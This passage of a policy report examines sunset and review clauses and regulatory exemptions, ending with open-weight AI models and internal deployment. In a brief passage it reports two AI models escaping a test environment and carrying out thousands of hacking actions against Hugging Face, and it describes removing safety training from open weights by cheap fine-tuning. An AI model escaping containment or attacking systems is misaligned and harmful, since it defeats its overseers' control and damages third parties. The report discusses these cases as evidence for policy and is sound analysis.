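The default is also weaker in practice than on paper. In *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) surveyed nine countries and the EU for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They concluded that the clauses had so far had "only limited effects" in reducing regulatory burdens. In their account, an existing regulation already has the backing of a ministry, a specialist agency and the interest groups that helped to pass it. A deadline alerts all these supporters, while officials who want less regulation have few natural allies.

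The same reasoning suggests that exemptions will be hard to end too. Firms that have built a business on an exemption are organised and know the deadline, while the people regulation would protect are scattered and may never have heard of the exemption. A temporary exemption ends unless it is renewed, but these firms will oppose letting it end. Whether such exemptions usually end on time is an open question, because hardly any study has tracked them as a group.

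### Studies of sunset laws

American states have tried sunsets most widely. Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and by 1982 thirty-six states had one. These laws mostly set expiry dates for agencies, not individual rules. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) explains that in Texas each agency first evaluates itself, and then the staff of a standing commission analyse its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings before the legislature decides.

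Agencies usually survive sunset reviews. Baugus and Bose, in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, found that several states had let most of the agencies and statutes under review continue, though often with changes. They think that legislatures, many of which sit only part of the year, value the reviews mainly as a way to bargain with the executive branch. An agency that needs a vote to continue has a reason to listen to legislators. But the reviews take time and money. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that twelve states had given them up, citing the cost, heavy lobbying, little public interest and the fact that few agencies were ever abolished.

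The largest claim for sunsets comes from Quandt and Jones's *An Iridescent Sunset* (2026), which contains the data and summary for their 2025 article. Using about sixty years of state data, beginning in 1963, they estimate that sunset provisions raised GDP per person by $14,000, or 59.8%. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, compares income changes in states that adopted sunset laws with changes over the same years in states that had not. It assumes that incomes in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

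That estimate is far too large to take at face value. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, Quandt gives a lower average of about 27%, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. Even this would add 2.4 percentage points to growth every year for a decade, when American income per person normally grows by about 2% a year. Closing a few licensing boards could not plausibly save nearly that much. Part of the explanation may be that many states adopted their laws in the late 1970s, when an oil boom was enriching some of them. Quandt acknowledges that a subset of states drives the largest estimates, that the average shrinks once he excludes poorly matched states, and that the gains taper off after about five years.

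The other method, synthetic control, compares the adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that closely tracked it before its law, to see whether the two diverge afterwards. Only Tennessee showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Tennessee reviews its agencies, and since 1991 its administrative rules have also expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, showed gains too small to distinguish from chance.

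Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy and describes the study in its *New Research*. This affiliation is a reason to treat the numbers with care, but it does not make them wrong. According to the study, earlier research found that sunset laws neither improved efficiency nor reduced state spending. The most defensible conclusion is that a first round of reviews can remove some of what is no longer needed, and that later rounds become routine as agencies learn how to pass them.

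Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied whether a sunset clause helps a bill pass, using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% of the bills had a sunset clause, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. This amounts to roughly 40 temporary laws and 35 permanent ones. After adjusting for other differences between the bills, they estimated that a sunset clause raises the chance of passage by about 60%, much less than the unadjusted difference.

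Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the idea in an experiment with 1,639 American adults recruited through an online work platform. Each participant read one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and it had no sunset, a five-year sunset, or a five-year sunset that would take effect unless the health department certified that the law had worked. About 90 people read each of the 18 versions.

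The sunsets did not raise support overall. They raised it for conservative laws, apparently because liberal readers became less hostile to them, but conservative readers did not become less hostile to liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and worry that sunsets may slowly tilt legislation to the right. The overall result is solid, but the asymmetry is less certain because the subgroups were too small for firm conclusions. The sample was also 52% liberal and 34% conservative, and the study took place in autumn 2019, when Republicans held the White House and the Senate. Members of the public may also react differently from legislators, who know how often Congress renews laws. The sunsets did make readers think Congress was less likely to keep an ineffective law. If that belief is mistaken, people may trust sunsets more than they should.

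In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist*, Bar-Siman-Tov studied Israel's parliament, where temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of these temporary laws expired, contrary to what scholars usually assume. But he found little sign that lawmakers used them as experiments to learn which policies worked.

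### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The best record of a sunset on an exemption comes from the US Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It barred state and local governments for three years from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for special taxes. About a quarter of American households were online at the time. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue.

The dates and changes in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

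| Congress acted in | Ban extended to | Change to its terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | Original ban |
| 2001 | November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 2007 | Broadband over phone lines covered; internet phone calls left taxable |
| 2007 | November 2014 | States that had dropped their old taxes could not bring them back |
| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None |
| December 2014 | October 1, 2015 | None |
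| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None |
| February 2016 | No end date | Remaining old state taxes to end by June 30, 2020 |

Congress renewed the ban eight times and then made it permanent. The sunset did some good in 2004 and 2007, because renewal gave Congress an occasion to update the definition of internet access that a permanent law would not have. By 2004 some states were taxing broadband over phone lines on the theory that it was a telecommunications service, and the renewal settled whether the ban applied. It also let states tax internet phone calls, which competed with ordinary calls that they already taxed.

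The last five renewals were attached to spending bills and changed nothing, and one lasted only eleven days. By then, The Tax Adviser (2015) observed, Congress had been debating the issue for almost two decades. The expiry date still forced a vote, but the vote was on keeping the government open, and no legislator was going to shut it down over a tax on broadband bills.

Congress even missed a deadline without much consequence. The ban on taxing internet access expired in November 2003, and lawmakers did not renew it until December 2004. They backdated the renewal to cover the gap, so a state that had rushed to tax access in the meantime would have gained little. This weakened the threat of expiry. The threat was also weak because many states would still have had to decide to impose a tax after the ban lapsed, and legislators are rarely eager to tax a bill that so many households pay.

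The 2004 renewal had also ordered a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found in 2006 at most weak signs that taxes on internet access held back the adoption of broadband. Congress had this evidence when it extended the ban in 2007 for seven more years, its longest extension. By one estimate, states and cities could be missing up to $6.5 billion a year in revenue, though this assumes that all of them would have taxed internet access. The seven states still taxing it in 2016 collected about $563 million in total.

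There is a case for the permanent ban on taxing internet access. A 6% tax on a $50 monthly bill would add $36 a year, and each person who goes online makes the internet slightly more useful to everyone else. But the ban gives tax relief to rich and poor households alike, and in 2013 only about 6% of people who stayed offline gave the cost of access as the reason. The ban was originally meant to protect a young technology, but by 2016 the internet was no longer young. *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes* (The Tax Adviser, 2016) reports that the Senate passed the permanent version that year by 75 votes to 20. The ban was one provision of a long trade law, which also raised the duty-free limit for parcels to $800.

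### The proposed bar on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters called this a learning period. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, and others cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. They argued that Congress had once kept states from burdening a young technology, and that the internet had flourished.

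The 1998 ban is only a loose precedent for the AI bar. It covered a few kinds of tax, ran for three years and let states keep the taxes they already had. The AI bar covered most AI-specific regulation, ran for ten years and would have suspended laws already in force. The history of the 1998 Act also helped opponents of the AI bar, because its three-year ban had become permanent. Advocates of a learning period had another example in commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing most safety rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft, originally until 2012. It has extended that ban repeatedly, most recently to January 2028. The extensions may be reasonable, since private spacecraft have carried few passengers and there is little experience to base rules on, but they too show that learning periods tend to be extended.

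The Senate's version of the AI bar tied it to federal broadband money. A late compromise would have cut it to five years and spared some state laws, including ones on child safety, but it fell apart. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar from the bill, which later made the 2017 tax cuts permanent. The Fagan and Bilgel figures suggest that a time limit may win over some opponents, but this proposal failed despite having one.

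The idea of blocking state AI laws has come back in narrower forms. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; quotation from Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The draft would put some federal rules in their place by requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. But a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

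GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to 2035. That Act, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, had a ten-year sunset. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, because its renewal was caught up in Congress's failure to pass a spending bill, and it was restored six weeks later. Congress had not changed its mind about the protection, so in this case the sunset ended an exemption for reasons unrelated to its merits.

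In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December Congress had enacted neither draft, and no federal statute generally displaced state AI laws.

### Review clauses in the EU

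The EU relies far more on reviews than on sunsets. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) examined reviews due between 2013 and 2016 in the European Commission's departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. Of 34 newer laws from the same departments, 32 had a review clause.

The auditors found that 69 of 85 reviews were late, by just over a year on average, and that the Commission rarely explained why. Full evaluations were about 16 months late. Some of the delay was reasonable, since member states had been slow to apply the laws or send in data. Of 88 finished reviews, 79 set out a clear conclusion or next steps, so most were more than a formality. The follow-up was weaker. Within six months of receiving a review, the European Parliament had responded to 17 out of 77, and the Council, which represents national governments, to 27. The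 auditors acknowledge that these figures do not count any later use of a review, such as in a hearing or in negotiations on a new law.

Neglecting a review can leave a serious problem uncorrected. In November 2013 a European Commission review acknowledged that the laboratory test for car emissions might not represent real driving, so cars might be exceeding the legal limits on the road. Two months later the Commission published its analysis for a new law on vehicle emissions without taking this into account. The Volkswagen diesel scandal broke in September 2015.

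Review clauses are often vague. Weber, Edwards and Huber (2017) noted in *EU Review Clauses in Need of Review?* that a single clause may combine terms, such as "review" and "report". The European Court of Auditors found one law that required an evaluation after three years and another that required only a report on implementation after ten. Reviews also often lack data. Nearly three in ten of the laws the Court checked did not require member states to monitor how the law was working, and two-thirds of the completed reviews reported gaps in their data.

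Practice has improved only partly since then. The OECD's *Keeping rules fit for purpose through evaluation and review* finds that only a quarter of EU member states require periodic evaluation of existing rules, and that few use a threshold test to decide when to start one. Many reviews therefore begin in response to current political concerns. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, still describes the quality of the EU's after-the-fact evaluations as "wanting".

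### The E-Commerce Directive's two-yearly reports

The review clause in the E-Commerce Directive required the first report by July 2003. The reports were to consider, among other things, whether the EU needed rules on notice and takedown.

The European Commission's *Premier rapport sur l'application de la directive 2000/31/CE* (2003) came out that November, four months late. It was still too early to say much, because member states had been due to apply the directive only since January 2002. The European Parliament's *Electronic commerce in the internal market* (2003) summarises the Commission's view that experience was "necessarily limited". Idema (2004), in *European Commission*, adds that e-commerce was still a small part of retail sales, although the Commission expected it to grow significantly. According to Galexia, a consultancy, the Commission was generally satisfied and proposed no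 revision.

This was a sensible answer in 2003. The clause required the Commission to revisit the question every two years, which would have brought the total to nine reports by the end of 2019, but the Commission did not keep to the schedule. It commissioned a study of the liability rules from outside academics, published a broad assessment in January 2012, and completed a full evaluation in December 2020, when it proposed the Digital Services Act. YouTube, Facebook's European business and most of the platforms now in the Act's top tier grew during those seventeen years. The clause covered the right question from the start, but the Commission faced no consequence for missing its deadlines.

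An earlier law might have been worse, because a notice procedure written in 2005 would have suited discussion forums and auction sites, and the Commission would have had no evidence from large social networks. But regular reports would at least have recorded changes in the number of notices and the size of the platforms, so the EU could have made an informed choice to wait.

### Ten-year reviews in the United States

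The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires American federal agencies to review a rule within ten years of issuing it if the rule has a significant economic effect on many small businesses. Each agency decides which of its rules meet that description and carries out the reviews itself.

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules that nine agencies had completed since 2001. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often than reviews required by law, most of which led to no change. This is partly a selection effect, because agencies are most likely to choose rules they already want to change. Even so, it suggests that a legal duty to review a rule is more likely to produce a report than to make the agency reconsider the rule.

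The US health department tried to turn this duty into a sunset. In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, it issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire if it failed to review them in time. The Biden administration postponed the rule and withdrew it in 2022, so it is not known whether the threat of expiry would have improved reviews or let useful regulations lapse because staff were too busy to review them. Such lapses were a real danger, since the department has thousands of regulations.

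Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, suggests a smaller version, in which an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would periodically check whether the agency's most economically significant rules had the benefits and costs predicted for them. Manns proposes a pilot study first, which is wise given how little evidence there is.

### Features that go with real reconsideration

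There is little evidence on the design of sunset clauses and mandatory reviews, and most of it comes from sunsets on agencies and emergency laws. But a few features recur where lawmakers did review the laws they had passed.

For a sunset clause to work, legislators have to vote on the provision itself. Congress improved the internet tax ban when it renewed it in a separate bill, but ignored it when the renewal was a line in a spending bill. Quandt's recommendations, written with state agencies in mind, similarly call for affirmative votes and no automatic extensions. Tennessee's rules fit this pattern because they lapse within a year unless the legislature acts. The swap-dealer threshold showed that it also matters who can change the date.

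A review needs evidence collected before its deadline. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022), Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze found that debates on renewing emergency laws against terrorism and COVID-19 were often short and poorly attended, partly because legislators had little information. They recommend that the law itself require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before the vote. For an exemption, the evidence has to be collected from years earlier, because exempt firms often report nothing. A review of the FDA's policy on laboratory tests would have lacked this evidence whenever it was held.

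The questions a review asks matter as much as its data. Wegrich and colleagues point out that asking only whether a regulation achieved its aim helps the regulation's supporters, while also counting compliance costs gives its critics evidence. For exemptions, the effect is reversed. A review of how much money exempt firms saved will nearly always favour renewal, so the sunset clause should also require an estimate of the harm that the ordinary rule would have prevented. Underhill and Ayres's conditional sunset could let lawmakers choose who bears the burden of proof, for example by ending an exemption unless an agency certifies that the harm has stayed below a stated level. Such clauses are still rare, and Underhill and Ayres's experiment measured only what readers thought of them.

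Reviewers must also be able to keep to the timetable. Australia gives almost all its government regulations a ten-year life, and an official review found that the system worked well overall, though it proposed some corrections. Texas staggers its reviews so that only some agencies come up at a time. If a review comes too early, there may be almost nothing to evaluate, as with the Commission's 2003 report. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary laws should be the norm in certain well-defined areas, but warns of their "potential political dark side". Legislators can use a deadline to extract favours from firms that depend on renewal, and firms may hold back long-term investment while they wait.

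Finally, ending an exemption, unlike ending a regulation, requires a workable rule to take its place. Officials have to apply rules that may have been written for a different kind of business, and they need staff to do it. The bills to end Section 230 do not include a replacement rule. If Congress reached the end date without one, it would have to choose between exposing every small forum to lawsuits and granting another extension, and its record on internet taxes suggests that it would extend.

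## Exemptions for open-weight AI models

Ending an exemption normally stops an activity or brings it under the ordinary rules, but this works poorly for open-weight AI models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights (its trained parameters) can keep using them even if the law later changes. The EU and the US have both exempted open models from some rules, mostly because of how developers release them, not because they are small.

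### Open-source systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions. The Act still covers systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring, systems that fall under its bans, such as the ban on social scoring, and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU did not change this article when it amended the Act in July 2026.

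*Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the exclusion largely formal, and that seems right, because the Act puts hardly any duties on a system outside those three groups, whatever its licence. A free spam filter gains almost nothing, since a proprietary one has almost no duties either. A free program that ranks job applicants falls into one of the three groups, so it gets no relief.

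Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists an exemption in Article 25(4). Companies that supply parts of high-risk AI systems must normally agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs. Suppliers that publish their tools under an open licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

### Lighter duties for open general-purpose models

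The exemptions for general-purpose models matter more. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results, and give information to companies that build on the models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as Recital 104 explains, releasing a model's weights may reveal little about the data used to train it.

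The EU granted the relief because it considered that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions already makes a model transparent. The second reason is partly right. A regulator can download an open model and test it, which the FDA could not do with laboratories' own tests. But the documentation would also show how the developer trained the model and what its own testing found, which the weights do not.

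The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the EU AI Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. EU lawmakers therefore allowed for open models becoming more powerful.

### Licences and monetisation

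In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models count as open. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Developers may require credit and may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and objective.

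The provider also must not make money from access to the model. It fails this condition if it charges companies but not academics, or if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertising there. It also fails if it collects users' personal data in return for access, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. A company that publishes its weights can sell optional extras, such as technical support, and still qualify.

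Under these guidelines, a developer loses the relief if it limits free use to small customers, but can keep it if a billion people use its model for free. This is a fair definition of openness, though it means the number of users never directly ends the relief.

The definition can also affect what developers publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to model a developer that chooses how open to make its model and pays a regulatory cost if it falls short of the legal standard. Suppose the developer would earn 100 from a partly closed release and 92 from one just open enough to qualify. If compliance costs 5, it stays partly closed and earns 95. If compliance costs 10, it opens the model just enough to qualify and earns 92. Developers of strong models generally prefer to stay closed because they can earn so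 much by selling access. The EU exemption spares them from preparing a few documents and appointing a representative, which is probably too little to change their minds.

### The American testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. White House officials described the framework to large AI companies on August 4. They have not published it, so what outsiders know comes from people briefed on it.

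According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The government gets 30 days to review a model before its release. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Three people gave Politico a similar account (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

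Reports differ on whether the exemption depends on the developer's nationality. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described it as covering open-weight models made by American companies. AskFuzz's *US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework* summarises a later report that the framework leaves out Chinese models as well. The difference matters little in practice, because a Chinese developer was never likely to submit a model to a voluntary American review.

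The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that exempt models might face review after a breakthrough in capability. Nobody has reported a measurable threshold for such a review.

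Exempt developers may not like this arrangement either. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that such frameworks will entrench the dominant companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the text was still secret and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Open-weight developers therefore cannot read the terms of their own exemption, whereas PredictIt's operators could at least read their conditions, even though some were vague.

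### State rules written for companies with customers' accounts

California changed its approach for open-source developers on age checks. A 2025 law requires operating system makers to collect a user's age or birth date at account setup and pass the age range to apps. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* why this suits Apple's or Microsoft's systems but not Linux, which volunteers and small teams distribute in many versions, some without central user accounts.

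After open-source groups objected, California legislators revised the rules in a 2026 bill to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and places lighter duties on the organisations that support it.

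The California exclusion makes sense for a volunteer project with no accounts, which has nowhere to ask for a birth date. But it depends on the licence and sets no limit on the number of users, so a large company that distributed a popular system under such a licence might claim it too.

### How far open models trail, and who uses them

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). By late 2026 the gap was near the bottom of that range in at least one dangerous area, hacking.

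The evidence comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In September, an American AI developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools without human help about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

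The chairs conclude that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind. But five months is not very different from six, and the comparison with Mythos Preview came from a competitor of Zhipu. More importantly, a capability too dangerous to sell in April was free to download by September. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in June that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do and not by how far behind they are. CNAS (2026) found that they could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. Capability is the better test for misuse, because a criminal only needs a model good enough to break into a target.

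Businesses also use open models. The chairs examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the chairs found that much of the use is hard to track.

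Developers may also offer free use as one stage of a business plan. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with such a licence does not qualify for the EU's exemption.

### The case for exempting open models

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations published a letter supporting open-weight models. They argued that these models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and help security, and asked governments to address real risks through targeted measures. CNAS (2026) pointed out in August that the letter does not mention China. Nvidia has a financial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run their own models, but the benefits are real.

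Open-weight models most clearly benefit their users. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. A firm can adapt its copy of the model, and the developer can't later raise the price of that copy or take it away. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which a closed model's customers normally cannot do. Even customers who stay with a closed model can refuse a high price because they have a free alternative.

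Bradford's calculation supports exempting most open developers. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. Many are small adaptations by people with no revenue. Requiring them all to write technical documentation would be expensive, and most of the models could do little harm.

Slater argues that duties should depend on what an actor knows and controls, and that openness should not be an exemption in itself. A company that builds an open model into a product can watch how people use it in a way that the volunteer who published the model cannot.

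Keeping a model closed does not make it safe. In July 2026, the month before the White House presented its framework, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. This incident makes the framework's focus on closed models easier to understand.

American officials also have a strategic reason not to burden American open models. If American developers faced a review that Chinese developers did not, more firms might use Chinese models, as Airbnb does. The House chairs want an American open-weight programme, and in September Congress advanced a bill to promote US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

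### The case for limits

A company that runs a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block an account and change the model quickly. It loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. Licence terms are a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues note that people in China allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes that the licence forbade.

Someone with the weights can also remove a model's safety training by training it a little more on new examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. The House chairs put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars.

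Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the new version if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, or about 9 × 10^21 operations, roughly 370 times too few to reach the threshold. The threshold sensibly spares ordinary customisation, but someone could remove every safeguard and remain far below it. Criminals would ignore the duty anyway, so the original developer's choices before release matter most.

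In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House chairs, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. It is hard to say how much a closed model would have slowed the attacker, but its provider might have noticed the attack and could have cut off the account.

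### Release method without a limit on capability

| Exemption | What qualifies | What ends it | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | Open-source licence | High-risk use, a banned practice or transparency duties | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Open licence, published weights, no charge | Systemic risk | Yes |
| US testing framework | Open model (reportedly) | Officials may extend the review | None reported |
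| California and Colorado age rules | Licence that allows copying, changes and redistribution | Nothing tied to size | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Free software outside commercial activity | Commercial supply | None |

The missing limits matter most in the US framework, because it is aimed at the dangers of powerful models and, by most accounts, exempts a model based on its release method alone. The EU's exclusion for systems has no limit on capability, but it ends when a system is put to a regulated use. The age rules and the Cyber Resilience Act are not aimed at the dangers of powerful models.

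This makes the American exemption the closest of the five to the fantasy sports clause, which described a kind of game without limiting its speed or stakes. The term "open-weight model" is at least as broad. Özcan and colleagues found that in mid-2025 some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so an exemption written with the small ones in mind also covers the large ones.

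Because the text is secret, it is impossible to tell whether American officials assumed that open models would stay behind. Politico described the exempt models as lower-cost software that did not yet match the best American products, which suggests that at least some people held this assumption. If that was the reason for the exemption, officials would lose little by adding a capability limit, because models that stay behind would never reach it.

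The framework is also voluntary, so an exemption from it relieves a developer of less than an exemption from a law would. Officials can test any open model without permission once it is public, but under the exemption they lose the chance to find a dangerous capability before the release.

### Why an end date cannot recall a model

PredictIt, India's money games and stablecoins all continue only while somebody operates them, and the law can reach that operator.

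On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model that was already on thousands of private computers.

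A closer comparison is the ten-year American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which let owners keep the guns they had. Unlike guns, which wear out, model weights last as long as someone keeps the file, and they can be copied any number of times.

The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, which is feasible for open weights because the developer or Hugging Face can delete the public copy. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of these to copies that other people have downloaded.

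Ending the exemption would still bind future releases, and it could bind companies that use existing models openly. Airbnb, for example, would obey a ban. The House chairs propose barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under EU rules, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product sold there already takes over the provider's duties. But the chairs warn that people can rename and adapt a model until its origin is hard to trace, and that replacing one can take months.

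Old models also matter less as better ones appear. This is less true for hacking, because an old model can still break into a system that nobody has updated.

A review date therefore has to fall before the dangerous release, but reviews are rarely that quick. Most of the reviews that the EU's auditors checked were late. In one case, an open model caught up with a closed model's hacking ability in about five months. If officials begin a review when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, an open model may have the same ability long before they finish.

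Özcan and colleagues propose instead that developers release the weights of more capable models only after a risk assessment gives credible evidence that safeguards would hold. If a harmless model is delayed, its users wait some months, but a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public. This favours caution for the few most capable models, though not for the hundreds of thousands of others.

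American law may make it difficult to require pre-release tests. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, and advises that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are. A testing requirement also binds only developers that a government can reach. When Zhipu published the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, it was already on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist.

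## Exemptions for AI research and internal use

AI law attaches most duties to a model's release, so a developer that keeps its model internal can avoid many of them without using the open-weight exemptions. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and AI companies now use unreleased models to write software and to help build the next models. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more permissions, such as the ability to run code on company servers or start a training run.

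### Two research provisions in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and used specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

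The science exclusion in Article 2(6) lasts as long as the model is used only for scientific research and development. The pre-release exclusion in Article 2(8) also covers commercial projects, but it ends when the model goes into service. Neither has a limit on computation, staff or budget, and developers do not have to tell anyone they are relying on one. According to the Act's preamble, any other AI system remains covered even if researchers use it, so the Act still applies to a commercial chatbot that a chemist consults.

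The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, suggests borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, the science exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception, but not work on making a company's training runs more efficient.

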